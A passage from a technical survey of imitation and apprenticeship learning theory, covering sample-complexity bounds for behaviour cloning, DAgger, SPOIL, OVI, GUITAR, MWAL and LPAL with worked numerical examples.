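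These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward function. A Bayesian learner with a reasonable prior would consider a hidden bonus of 950 very unlikely if other rewards are around 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of the worst cases, but the set must still include the true one.

### Better models, other evidence and explicit assumptions

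One response is to make the model of the demonstrator more realistic. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to include known human tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for immediate rewards that exponential discounting does not capture. They cite experiments in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even if it will never be perfect. Learning the model from data is harder. In one study, researchers inferred people's biases and rewards in separate steps and had considerable practical difficulties.

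Another response is to collect evidence free of the same biases, such as rankings of finished behaviour or a statement of regret. If a learner has a 10% prior on a perverse demonstrator, then even after it sees thousands of choices, mostly A, the probability that A is better stays at 0.9. The demonstrator then says that B would have been better. If such statements are right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of A change from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19, and the probability falls to 0.32. This one statement changes the probability when thousands of choices did not, because both explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour predict the same choices but different statements.

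The 95% figure is also an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't establish them. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money and think her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

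We would normally settle the question by watching Alice in other games, especially ones in which she knows Bob's cards. That works because we already assume that she pursues her goals fairly sensibly and that her goals stay the same from hand to hand. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's motives, and conclude that people must share many such assumptions. They hope that a learner given a few of these assumptions explicitly could infer the rest from data.

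## How many demonstrations it takes to match the demonstrator

A value-based prior favours some policies over others, but enough contrary demonstrations can outweigh it. Proofs about imitation usually rely on a stricter kind of prior. The designer gives the learner a class, which is a fixed set of candidate policies, reward functions or value functions, and the proof assumes that the true one is in the class (realizability). Everything outside the class has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

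With this assumption and enough demonstrations, the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's minus a small shortfall, ε. The learner may do better than the demonstrator, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will.

The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of policies in the class. Suppose the class contains a million policies, each with one fixed action for every state, and the demonstrator uses one of them. A policy that would depart from the demonstrator's actions somewhere in 5% of runs agrees with all of n demonstrations with probability 0.95^n, which is about 1 in 20 million when n is 328. Even if nearly all the policies were this bad, the chance that any of them agreed with all 328 demonstrations would be below 5%. The learner can therefore pick any policy that fits all the demonstrations and be 95% sure that it departs from the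 demonstrator in fewer than 5% of runs. It then loses less than 5% of the highest possible total reward. With a trillion policies, the learner would need 598 demonstrations.

### Representing the demonstrator's policy

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as classification: given a state, predict the demonstrator's action. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), worked out how much reward a learner loses through wrong predictions. Let c be the probability that the learner mispredicts the demonstrator's action at a given step, in the states that the demonstrator visits. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

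2√c · H².

The square root arises because the demonstrator may choose at random. The proof uses a threshold t to separate the states where the demonstrator takes the predicted action with probability at least 1 − t from the rest, which make up at most c/t of the demonstrator's visits. The learner loses at most tH² from the first group and at most (c/t)H² from the second, and the sum of these bounds is smallest when t = √c.

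For a demonstrator whose value is within Δ of the optimum, Syed and Schapire prove a second bound, 4cH³ + Δ. In a ten-step task, both bounds are uninformative until c is below 0.25%, because they allow the learner to lose all ten points. At an error rate of 0.01%, the first bound limits the loss to 2 points and the second limits it to 0.4 plus Δ. Good demonstrators are therefore easier to match. In an extreme case, an optimal demonstrator chooses at random between two equally good actions, and a learner that always picks the same one mispredicts half the time but loses no value.

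These bounds start from an error rate and do not give the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues found that number for policies in the form of a table, with a separate entry for every state and step. Consider a state that turns up at a given step in one run out of n. The chance that n demonstrations all miss it is about 37%. With S such states at each of H steps, a new run meets an unseen state with a probability of order SH/n. If a wrong action there forfeits the rest of the run, each such meeting costs up to H points, so the expected loss is of order

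SH²/n.

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. That includes interactive algorithms, in which the learner acts during training and asks the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches.

Knowing the transition probabilities helps. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues, copies the demonstrator exactly in states that appear in the record. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its behaviour statistically close to the record as a whole. This reduces the loss to order SH^(3/2)/n, which is a tenfold improvement for a hundred-step task, ignoring constants. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that the factor H^(3/2) is unavoidable with three or more states.

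They also found that knowing the demonstrator is optimal makes the problem easier. In three-state tasks where all the reward comes at the end, a learner with this knowledge can get its loss down to order 1/n, however long the task is. Without it, no algorithm can guarantee even √H/n with high probability. The value-based prior also draws on knowledge of the transitions and of the demonstrator's competence.

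### Why errors need not grow with the square of the horizon

The factor H² had a large influence on the field, because it suggested that cloning was unsuitable for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that it depends on the class of policies. Their argument resembles the one about a million candidates, in that it counts a whole run as either right or wrong. Until the learner first departs from a deterministic demonstrator, the two have visited the same states. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whether we follow the learner's runs or the demonstrator's, and mistakes have no opportunity to compound. If R is the highest possible total reward and δ is the permitted probability of failure, the loss is at most

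8R · log(2M/δ)/n.

The result holds for the usual form of cloning, which maximises likelihood, even if the class includes policies that choose actions at random. For a class of a million policies and a 5% chance of failure, about 2,800 demonstrations keep the loss below 5% of R. The simpler argument gave 328, but only for deterministic policies.

The bound can still depend on the horizon in two ways. First, R equals H if every step can earn a point. Second, the policy class may grow with H. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10^100 deterministic policies that always choose the same action in a given state, so log M is about 230. If the choice may differ at each of 50 steps, log M is 50 times as large, and the bound again grows with H², in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step is more like the policies that don't vary by step.

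But sharing weights does not make every long task easy. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to complete sequences of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order, and its errors increased with the length of the sequence. The demonstrator's network became more complex as sequences got longer, by a measure based on the size of its weights, so the learner probably needed a larger class to represent it.

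These results also limit what a learner can gain by asking the demonstrator questions. DAgger, a widely used interactive method, lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state reached, and trains on the answers. Its advantage depends on μ, the most reward the learner can lose through a single wrong action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When each step has its own policy, DAgger can replace R in the bound with μ, which makes the bound much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. When the steps share parameters, DAgger has no such advantage in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two candidate policies in which μ is only 1, yet every learner, interactive or not, loses reward of order H/n.

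Matching a demonstrator who chooses at random takes more data. Suppose a demonstrator picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise, where A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The frequency of A in the record will typically be off by 4.6 percentage points after 100 choices and by 2.3 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, so with n demonstrations the loss shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Rajaraman and colleagues had obtained a rate close to 1/n for such demonstrators, but only for the average loss over all possible records. In the example, a learner that copies the observed frequencies earns too much as often as it earns too little, so the errors cancel in the average. Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable if the guarantee has to hold for most individual records.

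### Representing what counts as a good answer

Joshi and colleagues assume a known class of reward functions instead of policies, which can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose each of 100 questions has two correct answers. A single reward function can specify them all. But for each question, a demonstrator who is always correct could give only the first answer, give only the second, or choose between them with equal probability. That makes 3^100 possible policies, not counting uneven mixtures.

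The reverse conversion, from policies to reward functions, loses nothing if the demonstrator is optimal. The designer can turn each policy in a class into a reward function that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it. The resulting reward class is no larger than the policy class, and a learner that does well under the reward function derived from the demonstrator's policy also does well under the true reward function.

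Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting even with unlimited data. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, and there are two hypotheses about which are correct. The true hypothesis lists 101 answers and the false one lists 100, with only one answer on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that answer. To keep the policy class as small as the reward class, the designer assumes that a demonstrator chooses evenly among all correct answers. Each demonstration therefore has probability 1/101 under the true hypothesis and 1/100 under the false one. Maximum likelihood always selects the false hypothesis, and every further demonstration strengthens the evidence for it. The learner then answers at random from the false list and is right 1% of the time.

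If the designer drops the assumption of even choice and allows every mixture of correct answers, the class becomes infinite, and maximum likelihood fails as it did in the smaller example with answers 0 and 1.

In the 200-answer case, the learner can give the answer that both hypotheses accept, which is what a majority vote among the hypotheses that fit the record would choose. But in larger classes, voting can be extremely slow to learn. Joshi and colleagues construct classes of M hypotheses in which it makes almost M/2 mistakes, or nearly half a million for a million hypotheses.

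Their own learner uses weighted votes. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. It then receives a correct demonstration, but no feedback on its own answer, and updates the weights as follows:

- If a hypothesis rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If a hypothesis accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
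- If a hypothesis accepts both, its weight stays the same.

Suppose there are eight hypotheses, each with a weight of 1. Five accept the learner's answer and four accept the demonstrated one, including two that accept both. The four that reject the demonstrated answer drop out. The two that accept only the demonstrated answer double their weight, and the two that accept both keep theirs, so the total falls from 8 to 6. The total never rises because the learner chooses the answer with the most weight, so dropping hypotheses removes at least as much weight as doubling adds.

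This limits the number of mistakes. The true hypothesis is consistent with every demonstration, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After k mistakes its weight is 2^k, which cannot exceed the starting total, M. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ M mistakes, or 19 for a million hypotheses. A modified learner that may give nine answers to each question, and needs only one to be correct, makes at most six.

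For questions drawn at random, Joshi and colleagues convert this into a number of demonstrations, which is of order log M/ε if the demonstrator is always optimal and at most of order log M/ε² if not. With a million hypotheses and an optimal demonstrator, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough to keep the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Their method resembles a multiplicative-weights algorithm that Syed and Schapire published in 2007 for tasks with several steps, but the bound for that algorithm scales with 1/ε² in both cases.

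Log M can still be large for neural networks. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting 32 bits for each parameter, so for reward networks with a million parameters, log M is up to 32 million. The learner would also have to keep a weight for every possible network. The theorem shows that learning from the reward class is possible in principle, but it does not provide a practical replacement for supervised fine-tuning.

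### Why rewards are not enough in longer tasks

Joshi and colleagues treat a complete answer as a single action. When a task has several steps, the learner also has to predict where its actions lead, and a reward function does not contain that information. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that knowing the exact reward function may hardly help, even if the task has only two steps and the learner can ask the demonstrator questions.

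For example, a building might have 1,000 rooms, each with two doors, one of which leads to a prize. A learner that knows the prize is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing still has to find the right door in each room, either by watching the demonstrator or by trying a door. The experience it needs is of order S/ε, where S is the number of rooms, so it grows with S and not with the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Text generation avoids this difficulty because the effect of adding a word to an answer is known.

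A value function contains the missing information. An action's Q-value under a policy is the expected total reward from taking the action and then following that policy, whether or not the policy is optimal. The demonstrator's Q-values identify the better door in each room.

### Two ways to account for the same loss

Learning from value functions relies on an identity that divides the gap between two policies into contributions from each step. If π_E is the demonstrator's policy and Q_E gives its Q-values, then

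V(π_E) − V(π) = Σ E[Q_E(s, π_E) − Q_E(s, π)],

where the sum runs over the steps, the states s come from runs of the learner's policy π, and Q_E(s, π) is the average of Q_E over the actions that π takes in s. Each term measures how much the learner loses by making one choice itself and then handing over to the demonstrator.

The identity also holds with the roles swapped, using the learner's Q-values in states from the demonstrator's runs. The hopping robot illustrates both versions, with a demonstrator that always hops and a learner that tosses a coin at every step.

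| Q-values and states | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's Q-values, learner's states | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Learner's Q-values, demonstrator's states | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the learner loses more from a wrong first choice because the demonstrator would have gone on to earn another point. It loses less at the second step because it is upright only half the time.

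The two versions require different things of the learner. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) uses the second in an algorithm called SPOIL. The states come from the demonstrator, so the learner needs only recorded demonstrations. But the Q-values are those of the learner's policy, which changes throughout training, so the class must contain the value function of every policy the learner might try. Enlarging the class may not achieve this, because it also gives the learner more policies to try.

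In exchange, SPOIL assumes nothing about the demonstrator, who may be inconsistent or respond to things the learner cannot observe. If every value function is a weighted sum of d known features, the bound on the number of demonstrations is of order d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and factors for the discount rate. For other classes of value functions, the bound grows with 1/ε⁴, because the learner's policy becomes more complex with every update.

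Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in a random environment with 500 states and 1,000 actions, in which seven features determined all the values. They used two demonstrators, one with a simple policy based on the same features and the other a neural network trained to behave like the first. SPOIL performed well with both. Behaviour cloning did much worse with the neural network, although the policies it could choose from included the right one. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours SPOIL because the environment was simpler than the demonstrator. In other tasks the demonstrator may be simpler, and cloning would then be the better choice.

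### Asking the demonstrator in the learner's own states

Viano and colleagues use the first version of the identity, so the demonstrator's value function is the only one their class must contain. However, the learner must visit states itself and query the demonstrator for actions there. Their algorithm, OVI, sets up a game between a policy and a value function. Because the demonstrator's Q-values are unknown, OVI looks for a policy that does almost as well as the demonstrator under every value function in the class.

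It learns the policy for one step of the task at a time, starting with the first:

1. Run the policy learned so far to collect a sample of states at the current step, and ask the demonstrator for an action in each.
2. Start with a policy that gives all actions equal probability.
3. Find the value function in the class under which the demonstrator's answers look best compared with the current policy.
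4. Multiply each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is its value under that function and η is a small number, then rescale.
5. Repeat the last two operations K times, use the average of the K policies at this step, and move on to the next.

This order matters because the states at each step depend only on earlier choices. If the learner updated all steps together, its sampled states would become outdated while it was still improving the policy.

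A single choice between A and B shows why the result is parity. Suppose the class contains two value functions, one in which only A is worth 1 and one in which only B is, and the demonstrator chooses A three times and B once. The learner starts at 50% for each. The demonstrator does better than the learner under the first function, so the learner raises the probability of A. Once that probability passes 75%, the demonstrator does better under the second function, so the learner lowers it again. With small updates, the policy settles near 75%. Given the same record, the Bayesian learner always chose A because it assumed that demonstrators usually pick the better action. OVI does not assume this, so it must guard against both value functions and ends up copying the demonstrator's frequencies.

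To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, OVI needs a number of answers from the demonstrator of order

H⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log(number of actions) · log(M/δ)/ε⁴,

apart from further logarithmic factors, where Q_max is the highest possible total reward and M is the number of value functions. If every step can earn a point, Q_max is H, and the bound grows with H⁹. Even for ten steps, two actions, a million value functions, a total reward of at most 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, it comes to about 12 billion answers before constants. Such a number cannot guide anyone's choice of sample size. The theorem matters because the bound does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

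Viano and colleagues also show that if the value class is convex, the number of answers the same algorithm needs grows only as 1/ε². A variant called OVI+ achieves this rate for other classes by reusing the demonstrator's answers, but the number of times the learner has to act in the environment still grows as 1/ε⁴. Another variant reduces both numbers to 1/ε², but it has to search through a list of all the value functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

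### Why recorded demonstrations do not suffice

A learner that has the demonstrator's value function and recorded demonstrations may not match the demonstrator unless it can also ask questions. Suppose a robot can enter a left or a right corridor, each with two doors. Both doors on the left lead to a prize, but only one on the right does, and the demonstrator knows which. Both corridors have the same value for the demonstrator, who always goes left. A learner that chooses actions by their value has no reason to prefer either corridor, so it goes right half the time. No number of recordings would show it which door to take there, because the demonstrator never goes right. The learner therefore cannot guarantee picking the correct door more than half the time, and in the worse case it loses a quarter of the prize on average. A single question in the right corridor would reveal the correct door.

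Viano and colleagues prove that this failure affects all offline methods that derive their policies from values in this way. In their example, which has three states, two possible environments and two value functions, the loss is at least 1/4 however much data the learner has. They also prove that every offline method, including cloning, needs on the order of S/ε demonstrations in some two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. Cloning would go left in the corridor example, but in these larger tasks it has to learn the demonstrator's choice separately in each state.

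However, if the demonstrator is optimal and its runs cover the relevant states well enough, SPOIL succeeds with a class that contains only the demonstrator's value function. Viano and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice, since a skilled demonstrator tends to avoid situations where a learner needs help.

### Small learners and large demonstrators

The advantage of value functions should be greatest when the learner's network is too small to reproduce the demonstrator's policy. Viano and colleagues tested this in four standard control tasks. The demonstrator's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, while the learners had layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. The offline methods, cloning and SPOIL, learned from ten recorded runs. The interactive methods, DAgger and OVI, queried the demonstrator about their own runs over ten rounds.

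With 64 units, cloning and DAgger performed well in all four tasks, but they got worse as the learner shrank. OVI had the best results across sizes and still did well with only two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI. OVI queries the demonstrator, as DAgger does, and learns values, as SPOIL does, so the results suggest that a small learner benefits most from doing both. The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because they used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, and because a network's width only roughly measures what it can represent.

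In a separate artificial task, many policies were optimal and the demonstrator followed one of them. OVI closed the reward gap with the demonstrator much faster than DAgger did, but its behaviour came no closer to the demonstrator's.

Viano and colleagues also apply the theory to language models that write out their reasoning. Joshi and colleagues' learner has to search for the best complete answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. OVI would split the search into 100 choices of one token each, but it would need a value for every partial answer and a demonstrator that can continue the learner's own drafts. Developers already use a larger model this way when they train a smaller model on text the smaller model wrote, but Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on language models.

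### When the demonstrator is outside the class

Sometimes the learner cannot copy the demonstrator however much data it has. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of self-driving cars that cannot recognise hand gestures and humanoid robots whose bodies move differently from ours. Such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, so the aim is to avoid the serious ones.

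If the learner knows the transition probabilities, a method called STILE finds a policy whose shortfall is at most

3D/(1 − γ) + a sampling error that shrinks with 1/√n.

Here γ is the discount factor, and D measures how far the closest policy in the class is from the demonstrator in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The first term remains even with unlimited demonstrations. STILE also has to compare every pair of policies, or about 500 billion pairs for a class of a million.

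Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use an earlier lower bound to show that, on some tasks, any learner needs a number of questions or trials proportional to the size of the policy class. That size can be as large as 2^H for a task with H steps, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This holds even if the demonstrator answers each question with the exact value of an action.

A practical method therefore needs a further assumption. Theirs concerns how well the policy class can improve a policy in the states the demonstrator visits. Let ε_Π be the largest difference, over all the policies and rewards under consideration, between the improvement available from the best possible actions and the improvement available from the best policy in the class. If ε_Π is small, the learner can compensate for actions it cannot copy.

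Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward function that distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner and improving the learner under that reward. With unlimited demonstrations, its shortfall is at most

H · ε_Π + H² · ε_opt + H · √(log M/k),

where ε_opt is the error in each round of policy improvement, M is the size of the reward class and k is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. If ε_Π does not grow with the length of the task, the unavoidable loss grows with H instead of H².

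During training, GUITAR can start the learner partway through a task, in a state taken from the record. This saves a long search for useful states, but the effort may be wasted if the learner could never reach that state itself. For example, a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not jump high enough to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from another source, such as a weaker robot of the same design, can reduce the data needed if those states cover the ones the best achievable policy would visit.

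The table gives the main bounds without constants and minor logarithmic factors. Unless otherwise noted, n is the number of demonstrations and M is the size of the class.

| Assumption | Access needed | Bound | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policy, separate table for each step | Recorded demonstrations | Loss of SH²/n | Long tasks with many rare states |
| Deterministic policy in a known class | Recorded demonstrations | Loss of R · log M/n | Demonstrator outside the class |
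| Reward function in a known class, single-step task | Recorded demonstrations | log M/ε demonstrations if the demonstrator is optimal, otherwise log M/ε² | Longer tasks with unknown transitions |
| Value functions of all the learner's policies (SPOIL) | Recorded demonstrations | d/ε² demonstrations with d linear features; growth with 1/ε⁴ in general | Learner's policies with values outside the class |
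| Demonstrator's value function (OVI) | Answers from the demonstrator in the learner's states | H⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log M/ε⁴ answers | No general guarantee from recordings alone |
| Policy class close to the demonstrator (STILE) | Recorded demonstrations and known transitions | Loss of 3D/(1 − γ) plus sampling error | Too many pairs of policies to compare |
| Policy class able to improve in the demonstrator's states (GUITAR) | Demonstrations and practice in the environment | Loss of H · ε_Π plus errors that computation can reduce | Demonstrator's states out of the learner's reach |

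## Surpassing the demonstrator by knowing which features are good

To guarantee that it will surpass the demonstrator, a learner needs knowledge about the reward that does not come from the demonstrations. For example, the designer of a driving system may not know how many points to deduct for a collision, but does know that collisions are bad.

### Why matching features limits the learner

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed or contact with another car. The weights w₁ to w_k are unknown. A policy's feature expectation μᵢ(π) is the total of feature i that it can expect to collect, discounted over time. Expectations add up, so

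V(π) = Σ wᵢ · μᵢ(π).

A learner that matches the demonstrator on every feature expectation therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. One version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and take its feature expectations as the current point.
2. Subtract the current point from the demonstrator's feature expectations, and use the differences as the weights of a provisional reward.
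3. Find the optimal policy for that reward.
4. Draw a line from the current point to the new policy's feature expectations, and move to the point on it that is closest to the demonstrator's.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining distance is at most ε.

The final point corresponds to a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the mixed policy's value is at most ε higher or lower than the demonstrator's.

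In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learner reproduced all of them. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. The learner scored 0.133 on the collision feature, and the demonstrator scored 0.117. The learner's higher score is a success if the designer wants a reckless driver, but not if the demonstrator just drives badly.

The limit applies only to the mixture. Some of its policies may be much better than the demonstrator, and Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect them and choose one. However, this relies on a person to recognise good behaviour.

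### A game against the worst possible weights

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) replaces matching with a game. It assumes that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so more of any feature is never bad, and the designer has to define the features accordingly. In the paper's simulator, for example, the collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise.

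The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator's policy, π_E. If both play as well as possible, the learner's advantage is

v* = max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢ · [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)].

The sum is a weighted average of the learner's gains on each feature. The adversary can minimize this average by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain, so v* is the largest minimum gain that any policy can achieve.

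v* cannot be negative, because the learner could use the demonstrator's own policy, which has a gain of zero on every feature. In the original version of the game, however, the learner can only mix deterministic policies, while the demonstrator may choose actions at random. Syed and Schapire therefore use the minimax theorem instead, which implies that v* would be the same if the adversary chose the weights first. The learner would then face an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator.

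The game value is positive exactly when some policy, possibly a mixed one, beats the demonstrator on every feature. For example, suppose a demonstrator collects 5 of one feature and 3 of another, and the learner has two alternatives.

| Policy | Feature totals | Gains over the demonstrator | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's own | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First alternative | 6, 3.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
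| Second alternative | 8, 2 | 3, −1 | −1 |

The first alternative guarantees a gain of 0.5 whatever the weights are. Mixing in either of the other policies would lower the gain on the second feature, so v* is 0.5. A feature-matching algorithm would aim for totals of 5 and 3 and count the first alternative's improvement as an error.

### Taking the signs away

A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for both features in the example, and adding a feature that is always zero, allows any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. These are the weights Abbeel and Ng allow.

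The first alternative's gains are now 1, 0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, so its smallest gain is −1. The second alternative's smallest gain is −3. The demonstrator's policy still has gains of zero, so v* falls to zero, and the learner can achieve it only by matching both totals exactly.

If the sign of even one feature is in doubt, v* is zero, because any gain on that feature is an equal loss on its negative. Syed proves that the learner must then match the demonstrator on that feature, though it can still improve on others. Suppose only the second feature's sign is in doubt. A learner that uses the first alternative two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time collects 6.67 of the first feature and 3 of the second. It matches the demonstrator on the second feature and gains 1.67 on the first. Its smallest gain is still zero, so this policy scores no higher in the game than the demonstrator's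 own.

Syed also describes the two extremes. A learner with only one feature knows the reward and doesn't need a demonstrator, while a learner with a separate feature for every state, plus the negatives of those features, knows essentially nothing about the reward and has to copy the demonstrator.

### Solving the game by changing the weights

With 100 states and four actions, there are about 10^60 deterministic policies, too many to list. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), instead keeps one weight per feature. It begins with equal weights and repeats the following steps for T rounds:

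1. Find the optimal policy for the reward defined by the current weights.
2. Compute that policy's gain over the demonstrator on each feature.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β^g, where g = [(1 − γ) · gain + 2]/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)).
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Because β is below 1, features on which the policy did well lose weight relative to the others. The next policy therefore gives more weight to features on which the demonstrator still does better. The final mixed policy picks one of the T policies with equal probability.

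In the example, MWAL starts with equal weights, which make the second alternative worth 5 and the first 4.75, so it chooses the second. This policy does badly on the second feature, so that feature's weight rises. Once that weight passes 4/7, the first alternative is better, and MWAL chooses it from then on. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, MWAL switches after 79 rounds. The mixed policy therefore uses the second alternative 7.9% of the time, and its smallest gain is 0.38. With 10,000 rounds, the share falls to 2.5% and the smallest gain rises to 0.46, close to the ideal 0.5.

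### The guarantee and its cost

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε.

If planning is exact, the demonstrations are long enough and the features describe the reward perfectly, this requires at least

- 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds, and
- 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))² demonstrations, where ε′ = ε/3.

With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 9,326 rounds and 10,785 demonstrations. With twenty features, it rises only to 12,133 rounds and 12,033 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds grows with k log k instead of log k. Their bound on demonstrations has an extra factor of k, but Syed and Schapire believe their analysis would remove it.

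The published number of rounds may be too low. The thesis version of the proof divides the gains by 4 to fit the game's scale, but seems to omit the corresponding factor when converting the result back into rewards. Restoring it would multiply the number of rounds by 16, to about 149,000 in the first case, though the number would still grow with log k.

A learner is sure to surpass the demonstrator only if ε is smaller than v*. If v* is 0.5, as in the example, a task with ten features would need more than 43,000 demonstrations. These are worst-case figures, and a learner may need far fewer in practice.

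### Fast drivers and bad drivers

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third test had no demonstrator, so the algorithm set the baseline to zero and looked for the policy with the best worst-case value.

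| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad demonstrator is easy to beat on every feature, so v* is positive and MWAL effectively ignores the demonstrations. The fast demonstrator already drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it on speed and v* is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement, but MWAL still cut collisions by more than half. Syed explains that MWAL did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case a slower learner would do worse than the demonstrator.

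### A faster algorithm with the same guarantee

MWAL has to solve a new planning problem in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to solve the whole game at once. Their algorithm, LPAL, represents a policy by x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. These numbers describe a possible policy if they are non-negative and satisfy

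Σ x(s, a) = P(start in s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a) · P(s | s′, a).

The left side adds up the visits to s over all actions, and the right side adds up the arrivals at s. Feature expectations are linear in x, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the x with the largest minimum gain. In each state s, the learner then chooses each action with probability proportional to x(s, a). This gives a single policy, so the learner doesn't need to pick one at random at the start of a run.

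LPAL was faster than MWAL in all the mazes that Syed and colleagues tried. In a maze with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds and the basic version of MWAL took 2,321 seconds. The demonstrators in these mazes were optimal. For a harder test, Syed and colleagues used the highway task again with three demonstrators, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored all the policies on 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights.

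| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both learners beat all three demonstrators on average, but MWAL did so by a much larger margin. The scores are puzzlingly high, because the largest possible feature totals are 10, 5 and 5, so no policy could average more than 6.67 if the weights were uniformly distributed and added up to 1. The weights in this test were probably on a larger scale, which would not affect the order of the results in each row.

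Each demonstrator already does as well as possible on one feature, so v* is zero in all three cases. Suppose the demonstrator drives at top speed. Two other policies might drive equally fast, one with just as many collisions and the other with half as many. Both have a smallest gain of zero, so LPAL's objective does not distinguish between them, and the solver can return either. Syed and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to break ties well.

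MWAL's weights can become very small but never reach zero, so in every round its policy is optimal for a reward that gives every feature some weight. If two policies are equally fast and equally good at staying on the road, MWAL must choose the one with fewer collisions. A designer could probably improve LPAL in the same way by adding a small multiple of the total gain to its objective.

Syed speculates that a related property, lexicographic optimality, may explain the driving results. A lexicographically optimal policy maximizes its smallest gain, then its second-smallest gain, and so on. In the earlier case with one doubtful sign, this criterion would choose the mixture that gains 1.67 over the demonstrator's own policy. Syed proves that the multiplicative-weights method finds such policies if their gains on the different features are all unequal, but can fail otherwise.

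### What the designer has to get right

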